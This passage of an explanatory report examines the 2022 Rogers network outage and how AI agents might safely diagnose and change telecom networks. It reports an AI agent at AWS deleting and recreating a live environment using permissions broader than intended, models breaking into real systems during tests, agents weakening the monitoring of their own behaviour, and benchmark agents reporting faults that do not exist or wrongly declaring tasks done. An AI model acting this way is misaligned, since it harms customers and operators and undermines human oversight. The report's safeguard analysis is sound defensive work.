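- It built a separate management network and bought backup links from other providers for its operations centre and other important sites.
- It replaced the risk-scoring algorithm. The new one would have rated the July 2022 change as high risk.
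- It limited the volume of changes in one maintenance window and added reviews for the riskiest ones.
- It gave all incident staff SIM cards from other operators.
- It introduced software that suppresses unimportant alarms, and partly introduced automatic rollback.

The most expensive repair is a second core, so that mobile and fixed services no longer fail together. Rogers's first estimate was $250 million, which it soon raised to $261 million, and McKenzie gave a figure of $286 million that October. Xona Partners thinks the separation would help contain a failure, but notes that Rogers will have two cores to maintain. It also judges that most of the roughly $11 billion Rogers promised to invest over three years is unrelated to the outage.

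Rogers reported in 2025 that it had completed the measures recommended by Xona Partners, and in July 2026 it told the regulator that they were still working, according to the CRTC's *General Information* page on the case. Strengthening the core has taken longer. The CRTC's *Staff Letter addressed to Howard Slawner* (2025) records that Rogers had indicated this work would continue in 2026.

Outsiders can't fully check the repairs. Rogers redacted the lines it deleted, the routers' default behaviour, the manufacturers' names, the workings of the new risk score and much of the timeline. It argues that attackers or competitors could exploit these details, which is a reasonable concern for a national network. But another operator can't tell from the public version whether its own routers have the same dangerous default. Rogers also claimed confidentiality for its entire response to a disclosure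 request, which CRTC staff called "highly unusual" in their *Staff Letter addressed to Jason Ball*. Xona Partners says Rogers produced a comprehensive root cause analysis for its 2021 outage but not for this one.

### What the investigators wrote about AI

Rogers's chief executive, Tony Staffieri, promised soon after the outage that the new investment would pay for more oversight, more testing and greater use of AI, according to MobileSyrup's *Rogers making progress on agreement for carriers to switch 911 calls* (2022).

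Xona Partners expects automation to play a growing part in keeping networks running. It says operators already use AI to help with configuration and troubleshooting, and it raises questions about how AI systems make decisions and whether their data is sound. It advises Rogers to keep auditing its automation tools, because an error in a tool or its data could cause an outage. These remarks are general, and Xona Partners does not assess an agent that edits routers.

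As one of its repairs after the outage, Rogers has automated part of the step that turns a method of procedure into a change ticket, which is close to work that an agent might do. This should reduce copying errors, but the July 2022 mistake was in the procedure itself, so a perfect copy would have included it.

### If an agent had made the edit

No agent took part in the Rogers outage, so any lesson about agents is an inference from how each safeguard works.

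Route limits should work just as well when an agent changes a filter, because a router counts the routes it receives no matter who made the change. But a limit is also a line of configuration. An agent told to remove unused settings might delete a limit that has never taken effect, for much the same reason that people deleted the filter. The protection is stronger if the agent that edits filters has no permission to edit limits.

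An agent would probably have made the old risk score more dangerous. Rogers began introducing the upgrade on 8 February 2022, so its record of successful phases took five months to build. An agent making small changes could build a longer record in one night, and each success would lower the score of the next change. If the agent also wrote the tickets, it could influence the rating by describing an edit as a minor clean-up. Rating every such change as high risk, as Xona Partners advises, avoids both problems because the rating then depends only on what the edit does.

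The effect of agents on the review of the plan is harder to predict. An agent told to carry out the approved procedure would probably have deleted the filter, as the engineer did. An agent told to look for faults in the procedure might have done better than the human reviewers. It could have looked up the router's default behaviour in the manual and compared it with the live configuration, which is tedious for a person at the end of a long checklist. However, if the agents that write and review the plan are built on the same model, both may miss the same fault.

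A laboratory test works the same way whether a person or an agent made the edit. Deleting the filter would have caused no visible trouble in a lab if its routers held only a few hundred routes. Agents could make tests cheaper and therefore more common, but an agent that also chose the test conditions could make them too easy.

Rogers's limit on changes per night would matter more with an agent, because software can make many edits before anyone notices that the first one went wrong. The cause of a failure might be easier to find if the agent's tools record every command with the exact time, because engineers could see what changed just before it. Engineers need to keep that record somewhere they can still reach when the core is down, since they couldn't reach the router logs in 2022.

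Because the management network shared the core, an agent would have lost access to the equipment just as the staff did. It would have received no telemetry and had no way to send a correction, however quickly it could recognize a flood of routes. If its model ran in an outside data centre that the operator reached through its own core, the agent would have stopped working altogether. With a separate management network, an agent might have shortened the 14-hour search considerably by comparing the night's tickets with the behaviour of the distribution routers. But a mistaken agent could also use that network to keep changing equipment during an outage, so engineers need a way to disconnect the agent that doesn't depend on the core either.

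Automatic rollback runs on the router, so it could begin even after an agent lost contact. However, Xona Partners could not tell whether it would have helped on Rogers' distribution routers, and a timed commit does not protect the network if the agent confirms the change too soon.

Spare SIM cards and emergency roaming would be just as necessary if an agent had caused the outage. Engineers would still need to reach one another to stop the agent and repair the damage. Customers' phones would remain attached to a working radio signal even though the core network was down, and their 9-1-1 calls would still fail.

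## How reliably do agents diagnose and configure networks?

In tests, current AI agents find most real faults when someone has described the symptoms accurately. They do worse when nothing is wrong, often reporting a fault anyway. They also do worse when they have to repair a large network without breaking something else. Nearly all the public evidence comes from benchmarks, sets of prepared tasks that researchers run on emulated networks. An emulated network runs real routing software on ordinary computers, so an agent can break it without cutting off customers.

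Diagnosing a fault, writing a configuration and executing a change are different tasks, and an agent's good score on one is weak evidence that it can do the others.

### Finding a fault

Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, introduced NIKA, a benchmark that tests only diagnosis. Software injects a fault into an emulated network, such as a broken link or a mismatched BGP setting, and the agent investigates with more than 30 tools. It then has to decide whether anything is wrong, which component is responsible, and what the cause is. Wang and colleagues ran three models on 150 incidents, twice each:

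| Model | Detects a problem | Locates it | Names the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS:20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of problems caused by overloaded resources. For overloads, it tended to give a vague diagnosis such as "transient congestion", even when the telemetry contained more specific evidence. Detection held up as the networks grew from an average of 11 devices to 101, but locating the fault and finding its cause became harder.

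Hè and Apostolaki (2026), in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, moved NIKA's tests to an emulated network of 1,191 devices and used newer models. They measured how well an agent located faults using F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of blamed devices that were faulty and R is the share of faulty devices that the agent blamed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.672 over 96 incidents, and 0.757 with a tool that works out consequences by formal logic. On the hardest incidents, where the symptom appears far from the cause, the tool raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.82. Hè and Apostolaki were testing their own tool, and stronger models have come out since, but the pattern suggests that the model is weak at following a long chain of effects from device to device.

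The best-known result from a working network is higher. Wang and colleagues report that Alibaba Cloud's BiAn system correctly identified the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents. BiAn can draw on Alibaba's records of past incidents, an advantage a general-purpose agent in an unfamiliar network lacks. Meta's Confucius and ByteDance's NetAssistant also help engineers run large networks. None of the three companies has released its test data, so outsiders can't check how well the results would transfer to a telecom operator.

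### False alarms on healthy networks

In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) point out that every NIKA scenario contains a fault, so an agent can't earn credit for concluding that nothing is wrong. They wrote 200 trouble tickets for eight small networks. Eighty describe a real fault accurately, 48 describe a real fault but blame the wrong device or cause, and 72 report a fault that doesn't exist. Three agents worked through all the tickets three times, and a language model graded their answers from 0 to 1.

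The agents averaged 0.93 on the accurate tickets. Tickets that named the wrong device or cause hardly affected them, because the real fault left evidence that contradicted the ticket. But on healthy networks, the three agents reported a fault in 11%, 16% and 24% of their completed runs. The logs show that they correctly disproved the reported symptom, then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity to blame. SADE, an agent that several of the same researchers had built with added troubleshooting playbooks, did worst, apparently because the playbooks gave it more things to find.

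The average false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 47% when Tseng and colleagues rewrote the false reports in non-technical language, with no device names or addresses. Claude Code, which had been the most reliable agent on the original tickets, reported a fault in 74% of its completed runs on the rewritten ones. Customers who complain about their phone service rarely know which router to name, so the vaguer tickets may be the more realistic test.

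Hè and Apostolaki found an even higher rate of false alarms. Without the logic tool, the strongest models they tested reported a fault on almost every healthy network. Their network was far larger, so it may have contained more oddities that the models could mistake for faults.

The harm from false alarms depends on how many tickets concern a healthy network. If 90 of every 100 did (an invented figure), an agent with a 17% false-alarm rate would report about 15 faults that don't exist and at most ten that do. Engineers would waste time on those 15 if the agent had read-only access, but an agent that can also execute changes may try to repair 15 things that were working.

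### Writing a repair

Older tests made writing configurations look like a solved problem. In one, NetConfEval (2024), models translated written requirements into configurations without working on a running network. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 100% for that test.

The scores drop when a model has to repair a large network. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) presents Cornetto, a set of 231 problems on networks of 20 to 754 nodes. For each problem, software generates a working configuration and then adds two to eight faults. The model receives the network's layout, the faulty configuration files and a list of symptoms, and must propose corrected settings. A verification tool then calculates where the repaired network would send traffic.

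Cornetto scores each repair in two ways. The fix rate is the share of broken requirements, such as "traffic from this router can reach that address", that the repair restores. The regression rate measures how much previously working behavior the repair breaks. The best of nine models fully solved only 25% of the problems. Partial repairs were common, and many introduced new faults. These faults don't affect the fix rate, so a repair that restores nine broken connections but cuts a working one scores the same on that measure as a repair that restores the nine and cuts nothing.

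Cornetto includes faults in the copying of routes between protocols, the mechanism that failed at Rogers. But its requirements cover only whether traffic arrives, whether the network blocks it, whether it passes a certain router, and how it splits across paths. They don't cover whether a router has enough memory for its routes, so a repair that risked a flood of routes like the one at Rogers could pass.

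### Applying changes to running routers

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on emulated routers running a manufacturer's own software. In each of 480 tasks, the agent could read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostics, wait, or declare the task finished. It had 20 turns, after which hidden tests checked how the network behaved. The best performer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with extended reasoning switched off, passed 85.2% of the tasks. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, passed 4.6% in the same mode.

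The NetConfArena result is much better than the 25% on Cornetto, but the tasks differ. NetConfArena's networks are small, and its agents can test and correct their work. Extended reasoning didn't always help. It lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate to 73.8%, partly because the agent sometimes sent several actions at once, received an error and gave up.

Agents also misjudged when they had finished. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly declared success in 3.3% of tasks. In about 12% more, the network passed every test but the agent ran out of turns without declaring the task finished. On a live network, an agent that doesn't recognise a finished job might keep making changes.

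Some failures came from missing knowledge of a protocol or command. In others, the agent knew enough but ignored the specification. One agent replaced the addresses in the task with its own scheme, so its configuration was sensible but didn't fit the specified network. Other agents kept running checks without acting on the results. *TelcoAgent-Bench* (2026) reports a similar weakness in telecom troubleshooting, where advanced models understand the problems well but have trouble following a prescribed sequence of steps.

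### A command that erased another

One of NetConfArena's successful runs contains a typical configuration error. The task involved four routers, Aria, Brick, Core and Eason. They used RIP, a simple routing protocol in which routers prefer the path with the fewest hops and treat a destination 16 hops away as unreachable.

Traffic for one block of addresses had to enter Core through a particular interface. The agent made the other entrance, Ethernet0/0, less attractive by adding five hops to the route that Core announced there. Next, it had to make a second block unreachable from Eason, so it added 16 hops to that block's route on the same interface. These were the two commands, with P1 and P3 standing for the two blocks:

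```
offset-list P1 out 5 Ethernet0/0
offset-list P3 out 16 Ethernet0/0
```

Core accepted both commands without an error message, but it keeps only one such rule for each interface and direction, so the second command replaced the first. Aria's traffic for the first block went back to the unwanted entrance. The second command also cut off the wrong router. Aria lost its route to the second block, while Eason still had one through Brick.

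The agent waited 30 seconds for the routes to spread, checked the routing tables, read Core's configuration and found that the first rule was missing. It restored the rule and looked for another way to block Eason. After 19 turns, the network passed every hidden test.

The benchmark counts this run as a complete success because it tests only the final state. On a live network, customers behind Aria would have been unable to reach the second block for at least half a minute. The tests can also miss lasting damage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass them all while leaking routes to places they don't belong, because the tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly prohibits it.

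### Scoring safety as well as success

Zhou and colleagues do check the steps in between. In NetArena, which they first released as NetPress, a run of T steps counts as safe only if

s_t satisfies C for every t from 1 to T,

where s_t is the state of the network after step t and C is the set of constraints, such as not disrupting a working service. An agent can therefore solve the task and still fail on safety. In one case, an agent assigned incorrect addresses and broke existing connections. In another, it deleted a running piece of software and interrupted the service. Some models erred the other way and failed to act even when a safe repair existed.

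Agents in NetArena averaged only 24% correctness, but they used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, which are too old to show what current agents can do. The finding about sample size is less dated. On 150 tasks involving cloud software, two agents looked about equally correct and safe, but on 2,000 tasks, one was noticeably less safe. With N tasks and a success rate p, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). For a success rate of 50%, that is 8 percentage points with 150 tasks and about 2 with 2,000.

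An agent's tools can matter as much as its model. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the same task through two interfaces on an emulated network shared by several customers. The agent failed all six runs with a raw command line, but succeeded in all six when it could request a service in a fixed format and leave other software to validate and apply the change. The second method also cost roughly a tenth as much. *ANI-Gamut* cites a similar result from OperAID, a benchmark for repairing 5G core networks, where adding read-only diagnostic tools raised an agent's success rate from 11% to 61%.

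In Bracciale and colleagues' experiment, no run damaged another customer's service, even when the agent failed its task. They attribute this to the network isolating customers from one another, rather than to the agent's care. The same agent might do more harm on a network without that isolation.

### The gap between capability and assurance

Bilal and colleagues describe a "capability-assurance gap" in the 185 works they reviewed. The evidence is fairly strong for agents that read information and diagnose faults with tools, much weaker for agents that change configurations, and weaker still for closed loops. Operators can therefore give an agent new powers faster than anyone can show that it uses them safely.

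Part of the reason is that researchers often test agents and safeguards separately. A configuration checker may have a long record in network engineering, but that doesn't show that an agent can use it successfully. Bilal and colleagues keep the evidence on agents apart from the evidence on safeguards, so their conclusion is more cautious than one based on a count of promising papers.

The 2026 benchmarks have added more evidence about what agents can do than about whether operators can safely rely on them. NetConfArena tests agents on changing a network, checking it and changing it again. But it doesn't cover rollback or networks with equipment from several manufacturers, both of which matter to a telecom operator.

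Few of the tests involve mobile networks. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the lack of telecom-specific benchmarks makes it harder to judge how robust these agents are. *CTBench* (2026) partly fills this gap with troubleshooting tasks on a telecom network that uses equipment from different manufacturers.

### How many successful changes would be enough?

A pass rate that looks excellent in a benchmark can be far too low for an operator. An agent that makes 1,000 changes a day and gets 99.9% of them right makes one mistake a day on average. Most mistakes are minor, but if even one change in 100,000 causes a serious failure, the agent's 365,000 changes a year would cause about 3.7 serious failures.

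Showing that an agent is even that reliable takes a very large number of trials. If each change has a probability p of causing a serious failure, and the changes are independent, then the probability of seeing no failures in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 changes cause a serious failure, an operator would need about 300,000 trials without one. A single failure would raise that number to about 470,000. At 1,000 changes a day, 300,000 trials would take 300 days on the live network, with customers bearing the risk.

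Small experiments fall far short of this. Six runs without a failure, as in the experiment by Bracciale and colleagues, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. The five successful phases that helped lower the risk score at Rogers are compatible with a rate of up to 45%. Both figures come from the exact formula, since 3/n is inaccurate for so few trials.

Making the trials independent and similar to the work the agent will do is harder than paying for them. Tseng and colleagues spent about $165 on 600 diagnostic runs, so 300,000 runs at that price would cost around $80,000. Running the same 200 scenarios 1,500 times each would reach that total, but an agent that handles those scenarios well may still fail on a new one. An operator that replaces the agent's model or tools also has to consider whether the earlier trials are still valid evidence.

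Ideally, an operator would compare the agent's error rate with that of its engineers. NIKA, FaulT-Bench and NetConfArena don't allow this because they compare agents only with other agents. A fair comparison would give both groups the same changes to make and count serious failures separately from minor ones. Without one, the evidence doesn't indicate whether agents are safer or more dangerous than people.

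### Does faster change bring more outages?

The expected number of outages is the number of changes multiplied by the probability that each one causes an outage. If an operator's agent makes ten times as many changes as its engineers did, each change must be a tenth as likely to cause an outage for the expected number to stay the same.

But the risk per change may not stay the same. Ten small edits may be safer than one large one, but not if an agent makes all ten before the effects of the first appear. The agent may also repeat one misunderstanding on every router it touches. The failures would then not be independent, and as many could happen in one night as would otherwise be spread over a year.

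It is hard to tell whether faster change has already made outages more common. In *Eight outages in six days*, Nandlall (2026) considers accelerating software changes as one possible cause of a run of failures at Microsoft, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere. Outages sometimes coincide by chance, so this run can't settle the question. Testing the claim would require operators to publish how many changes they make, how many go wrong, and the size and type of each change.

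## What should an agent be permitted to do?

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the incident gave this account to the Financial Times, according to GeekWire. Kiro usually needs two people's approval to deploy a change. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) reports that this time Kiro had inherited its operator's elevated permissions, which a configuration error had made broader than intended.

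Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with them. An AWS spokesperson said in Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it takes any action. The Financial Times reported a second incident, but Amazon told GeekWire that it happened outside AWS.

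The two accounts of the December incident are compatible, because the misconfigured role made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Amazon is right that a person or script with the same role could have done the same damage. But a script deletes only what its author wrote it to delete, while an engineer who asks an agent to fix a fault may not realise that the agent might delete something. An overly broad role is therefore probably more dangerous when an agent has it.

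After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones that customers use. It is less clear whether Amazon added rules specifically for AI-assisted changes. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied this to Rogelberg (2026, *Proceed with caution*) and later called reports of new approval requirements false. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, but that the reference was deleted before the meeting on the outages. Another internal document introduced temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 important retail systems, according to NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering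 systems*.

Peer review and the added friction both depend on which system is at risk, regardless of which tool the engineer used. This seems sensible, because an agent can cause harm without permission to make changes. In the one retail incident that Amazon linked to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the engineer's permissions determined how much damage that advice could do.

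### Narrowing an agent's permissions

These are cloud and retail cases, but network equipment also allows or refuses actions based on an account's permissions. The usual remedy for overly broad accounts is least privilege, giving each account only the permissions its work requires. The agent at the railway station, for example, tilts one cell's antenna to relieve evening congestion, and the operator can narrow the agent's permissions in several steps.

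An agent first needs its own account, so that it doesn't inherit an engineer's permissions. The account helps only if the equipment can identify it. When the agent works through a controller, the base station may receive only the controller's username, so the controller has to check what the agent is allowed to do.

The operator can then limit how long the agent's credential, the password or digital key that proves its identity, stays valid. A ticketing system could issue the credential at the start of a maintenance window and let it expire at the end, so that an agent someone forgot to shut down can't resume work a week later. Equipment often checks credentials only at login, so the operator also has to close any session still open when the credential expires.

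The operator can limit the agent to one region by creating its account only on base stations there. If the agent mistakenly tries to send a command to a core router, it can't log in. The operator can also limit the agent's commands by replacing a general command line with narrow tools, as Bilal and colleagues recommend. A tool that accepts only a cell name and a change in angle can't restart a router, whatever the agent writes.

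Finally, the operator can set a budget. Bilal and colleagues limit the total cost of an agent's n steps:

c(τ₁) + c(τ₂) + … + c(τₙ) ≤ B

Here τᵢ is the tool call at step i, and c is how much of the budget B that call uses. If each configuration change uses 1, each query uses 0 and B is 10, the agent must stop after ten changes. Bilal and colleagues propose similar limits on time and on the amount of text the model processes. They also propose that the agent stop when evidence is missing, a check fails or its observations keep contradicting each other. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. A limit on the number of changes would not have prevented the Rogers outage, though, because a single deletion was enough to start it.

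### One antenna angle and nothing else

Some equipment can itself enforce some of the limits on an agent. *Network Configuration Access Control Model* (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018) defines access rules for NETCONF, the protocol that lets programs edit a device's settings. The settings form a tree, and a rule can permit or deny a group of users operations such as read, create, update and delete on one branch. The device checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, the defaults allow reading and most commands, such as locking the configuration, but refuse writing.

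This rule lets the station's agent change the tilt of one cell:

```
<rule>
  <name>permit-station-tilt</name>
  <path xmlns:ex="http://example.com/ns/radio">
    /ex:cells/ex:cell[ex:name='station-1']/ex:tilt
  </path>
  <access-operations>read update</access-operations>
  <action>permit</action>
</rule>
```

The path is invented, and a real one would come from the data model for the equipment. To make sure that the agent can edit nothing else, the operator adds three more rules for the agent's group:

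1. Deny creating, updating or deleting any other setting.
2. Permit the commands that the agent needs to read, edit and commit.
3. Deny every other command.

The first of these repeats the default, but it prevents a broader rule from giving the agent more access, provided the agent's rules come before the broader one in the list.

Suppose the agent changes the tilt from four degrees to five. The device checks that the agent may use the edit command and update that setting, then writes the new angle to the candidate configuration. When the agent commits, the device compares the candidate with the running configuration and checks the agent's permission for every setting that differs. Only the tilt differs, so the commit succeeds. If the agent tried to delete a routing filter instead, the device would return an "access-denied" error and increase its count of refused writes. The operator could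 watch for a rise in this count, which may mean that an agent is attempting work outside its task.

Some accounts bypass these rules. Bierman and Bjorklund allow for a recovery session with unlimited access, so that an administrator can repair a broken set of rules. Superuser accounts in YumaWorks' NETCONF server have the same exemption, and the company's *Access Control* advises against using them in normal operation. If an agent inherited such an account, none of the four rules would restrain it.

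### What access rules can't express

The rule for the station specifies which setting can be changed but not which values are safe, so it permits a change of one degree or twenty. A data model can limit the angle to what the antenna supports, but that range may include angles that would leave a nearby road without coverage. The rule also has no field for the time of day, the number of edits or the ticket that justified them.

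Edits that are individually permitted can be harmful together. Suppose two neighbouring cells cover the same stretch of road, and the agent is permitted to tilt either antenna. Tilting one down is harmless because the other still covers the road, but tilting both down leaves a gap where phones can't connect, even to emergency services. If each cell has its own base station, each station checks only its own rules, and both allow the change. Routers have the same problem on a larger scale.

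Access rules also leave gaps within a single device. A data model may offer a choice between two groups of settings, where creating one group automatically deletes the other. Bierman and Bjorklund don't require permission for that deletion. Two data models may also control the same function, so an agent that is barred from using one may be able to use the other. A software update can also add commands that the existing rules don't cover.

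Even an agent without write permission can disrupt a network, because under the default rules it could lock the configuration and prevent engineers from making an urgent repair. Restricting what the agent can read could also mislead it. The device silently omits settings that the agent isn't allowed to read, so an agent looking for a filter might conclude that it doesn't exist.

An operator can close some of these gaps with a program that sits between the agent and the equipment. At the station, this program could cap the size and number of tilts, and block a tilt if the antenna's neighbour has already moved. But someone has to anticipate each dangerous combination.

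### Separating the proposal from the commit

A stricter design doesn't let the agent write to live equipment. The agent drafts a change, and a separate program with its own account decides whether to commit it. Zhang and colleagues propose an architecture based on this separation, in which language models interpret requests, gather evidence and write proposals, but only controllers and change-management systems are authorized to execute them.

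Bilal and colleagues express the decision as a gate, g, which allows a proposed change a only if three conditions hold:

g = 1 if Π(a) = 1, I(x ⊕ a) = 1 and Integrity(E) = 1; otherwise g = 0

Π(a) checks whether the operator's policy allows change a. I(x ⊕ a) checks whether the network's invariants, such as emergency calls being able to connect, would still hold after applying a to the current state x. Integrity(E) checks the source and consistency of the evidence E behind the proposal. The model's confidence isn't part of the formula, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for a failed check. But the gate can still pass a harmful change if the evidence is out of date, a checker has a bug, or nobody included the relevant invariant.

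In NETCONF, letting the agent edit the candidate configuration but denying it the commit command doesn't guarantee this separation, because the access rules don't distinguish between the candidate and the running configuration. If the device also accepts direct edits to the running configuration, an agent that may change the tilt in the candidate can also change it in the running configuration without a commit. It is safer to keep the draft off the device and give the agent's account only read access to the device.

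The program that commits the change must also apply exactly the version that passed the gate. Otherwise, the agent could alter the draft after approval. Some gates will include a human reviewer, who may or may not notice a bad change.

### A contract for each level of autonomy

Bilal and colleagues combine these controls in what they call an operational assurance contract. For an agent at autonomy level k, the contract is

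C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)

T_k covers the agent's tools for reading, proposing and executing, and G_k its gates. The contract adds R_k, the evidence that the agent must collect before it reaches a conclusion or acts. U_k covers rollout, rollback and audit, while B_k sets the budgets. The requirements grow with the agent's authority:

| Level | Tools | Required evidence | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
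| Copilot | Search, retrieval and summaries | Sources for its observations | Redaction of sensitive data, citations, rate limits |
| Analyst | Reading and diagnostic tools | Possible causes, with checks for contradictions | Stop rules, referral to a person, no unsupervised changes |
| Planner-executor | Reading, proposing and a limited set of approved actions | The exact edit, its preconditions and risk, and evidence that rollback is possible | Policy and invariant checks |
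| Closed loop | Continuous reading and a narrow set of actions | Continuous monitoring, the trigger for acting, evidence of recovery | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback, regular audits |

An agent's run satisfies the contract only if every executed action passed its gate. If the Financial Times' account is correct, the Kiro agent skipped its usual approval, so its run would have failed this test even if the new environment had worked immediately.

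The contract can also make permission depend on the proposed change, Δ. Bilal and colleagues suggest this risk score:

Risk(Δ) = α · Blast(Δ) + β · Novelty(Δ) + γ · (1 − Coverage(Δ))

Blast is the change's potential impact, Novelty is how far it departs from known safe changes, and Coverage is how well tests exercise the edited settings. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each part counts. The agent may execute the change only if the score is at or below the threshold for its autonomy level.

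Suppose that each part runs from 0 to 1, the weights are equal and the threshold is 0.4. A one-degree tilt with a blast of 0.1, a novelty of 0.1 and a coverage of 0.9 scores 0.1, so the agent may execute it. Deleting the filter at Rogers might have a blast of 1, a novelty of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.2, for a score of about 0.77. Even if earlier successes reduced its novelty to zero, it would score 0.6 and still need someone else to execute it. (All these values are invented, and a poor choice of weights could reproduce the mistake in Rogers's old risk score.)

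Bilal and colleagues offer the contract as a template for designing and reporting on agents. They don't claim that anyone has implemented or tested all of it at every level.

### Why the limits belong outside the model

An operator could also write limits into the agent's instructions, such as never to touch a core router. These instructions are useful, but they only work if the model interprets them correctly and follows them. Several incidents in 2026 show why operators shouldn't rely on them alone. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sometimes taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own behaviour. The Australian portal case that Pearce cites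 is another example.

None of these incidents involved a telecom network, but similar mistakes could happen in one. An agent might believe it is working on a laboratory copy of a network when it is connected to the live one. An instruction to experiment only in the laboratory wouldn't help, because the agent would think it was complying. A laboratory credential that live routers reject would stop the agent from changing them. For similar reasons, the agent's account shouldn't have permission to edit its own logs, budget or access rules. These limits would also reduce the harm if an attacker misled the agent or stole its credentials.

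External limits can fail too. People misconfigured the access controls at Amazon and the test environment at Anthropic. Before the agent starts work, an operator should therefore use the agent's account to attempt forbidden changes on isolated equipment and confirm that the equipment refuses them.

### What narrow permissions cost

Narrow permissions also prevent useful repairs. If the cell at the station is slow because the link behind it is failing, an agent that can only tilt the antenna can't repair the link. It might tilt the antenna anyway, which would shift some traffic to other cells and make the real fault harder to notice. Permission for only part of a repair can be worse than none, because an agent that can edit only three of the four routers in a customer's private network may leave a change half finished.

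The rules also take work to maintain. Bierman and Bjorklund note a concern that operators won't widely adopt a complicated access control system because it is too hard to use. An operator with thousands of devices has to keep the rules on all of them correct through every software update and change of task. An engineer under pressure may find it easier to give the agent a broad role, which recreates the problem the rules were meant to prevent.

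Read access usually offers more benefit for its risk than write access, as the large gain from read-only diagnostic tools in the OperAID benchmark suggests. Bilal and colleagues recommend broad read access and narrow write access, with closed loops only for low-impact actions that operators can verify well. Even read access needs limits, because telemetry can reveal customers' identities and locations. Bilal and colleagues want operators to remove unnecessary personal data before it reaches the model, since filtering the model's output is too late.

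Before giving an agent write access, an operator can compare the time the agent would save with the harm it could cause. As an invented example, suppose that permission to edit route filters lets an agent end an incident one hour sooner for 10,000 customers. Each successful use then saves 10,000 customer-hours. The Rogers outage caused up to about 312 million customer-hours of lost service, if all 12 million customers were without service for 26 hours. Compared with leaving the work to engineers, the permission would do more harm than good if it added more than one such outage per 31,200 uses.

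Even if engineers never caused such an outage, the 3/n rule means that showing the agent stays below that rate would take about 94,000 uses without one. An agent that needs the permission twice a year could never reach that number on a live network. For rare repairs to the core, the operator can let the agent find the fault and draft the edit, but not commit it. Permission to tilt an antenna is easier to justify, because the agent might use it every evening and a mistake affects far fewer people.

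## Can a dangerous change be caught before it goes live?

The gate that Bilal and colleagues propose depends on whether the network's invariants would still hold after a change. Software can often check this without touching live equipment, by calculating or simulating how the routers would respond. Such checks catch many dangerous changes, but they miss a change if nobody thought to test for the harm it does, or if the harm depends on something the software leaves out.

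### From spelling mistakes to laboratory tests

An operator can run quick checks on every change and run slow ones only on the changes that pass. The deletion that started the Rogers outage shows what each kind of check can find.

Syntax and schema checks come first, and they establish that every command exists and every value has the right form. NetLLMBench, a benchmark described in *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025), compares a model's output with a schema before testing how that output behaves in an emulated network. A change that deletes a filter would pass the syntax and schema checks because the file would still be well formed.

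Policy checks compare the change with the operator's own rules. One rule might require every command that copies routes between protocols to name a filter, which would stop the deletion. But the rule checks only the text of the configuration, so a filter that lets everything through would satisfy it.

Some policy checks also need facts about the network. For example, a request to give one laboratory access to a server may conflict with a block on its whole department. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tested whether language models notice such conflicts. Fine-tuned models missed 35% to 48% of them, mainly because they couldn't reliably identify which groups and links a policy covered. The miss rate fell by more than 30 percentage points when the system made the model look up these facts before deciding. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so current ones may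 miss fewer, but a database is still a safer source of group membership than a model's memory.

Formal analysis calculates which routes every router would choose after the change. Emulation runs the routers' real software, so it reproduces quirks that a calculation may leave out. Operators can run several of these tools on a digital twin, a regularly updated copy of the network's layout, configuration and state. Laboratory tests use physical equipment.

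Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) compare these methods in *Aether*. A mathematical model can cover a very large network but represents it least accurately. Simulation, emulation and physical copies are progressively more accurate but can handle progressively less of the network. An operator may therefore need a mathematical model to see a change's effect across the country, and a real router to see when it would run out of memory.

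### Calculating routes that don't exist yet

Batfish, an open-source tool for formal analysis, reads configuration files and translates each manufacturer's commands into a common model. It then simulates the messages between routers until their routing tables stop changing, and uses those tables to calculate where each router would send traffic for every block of addresses.

In their Cornetto benchmark, Protogeros and colleagues turn this result into a graph for each block, with an arrow from every router to the next one on the path. A router can reach the destination if the arrows from it lead there. If they lead back to a router already on the path, the traffic loops.

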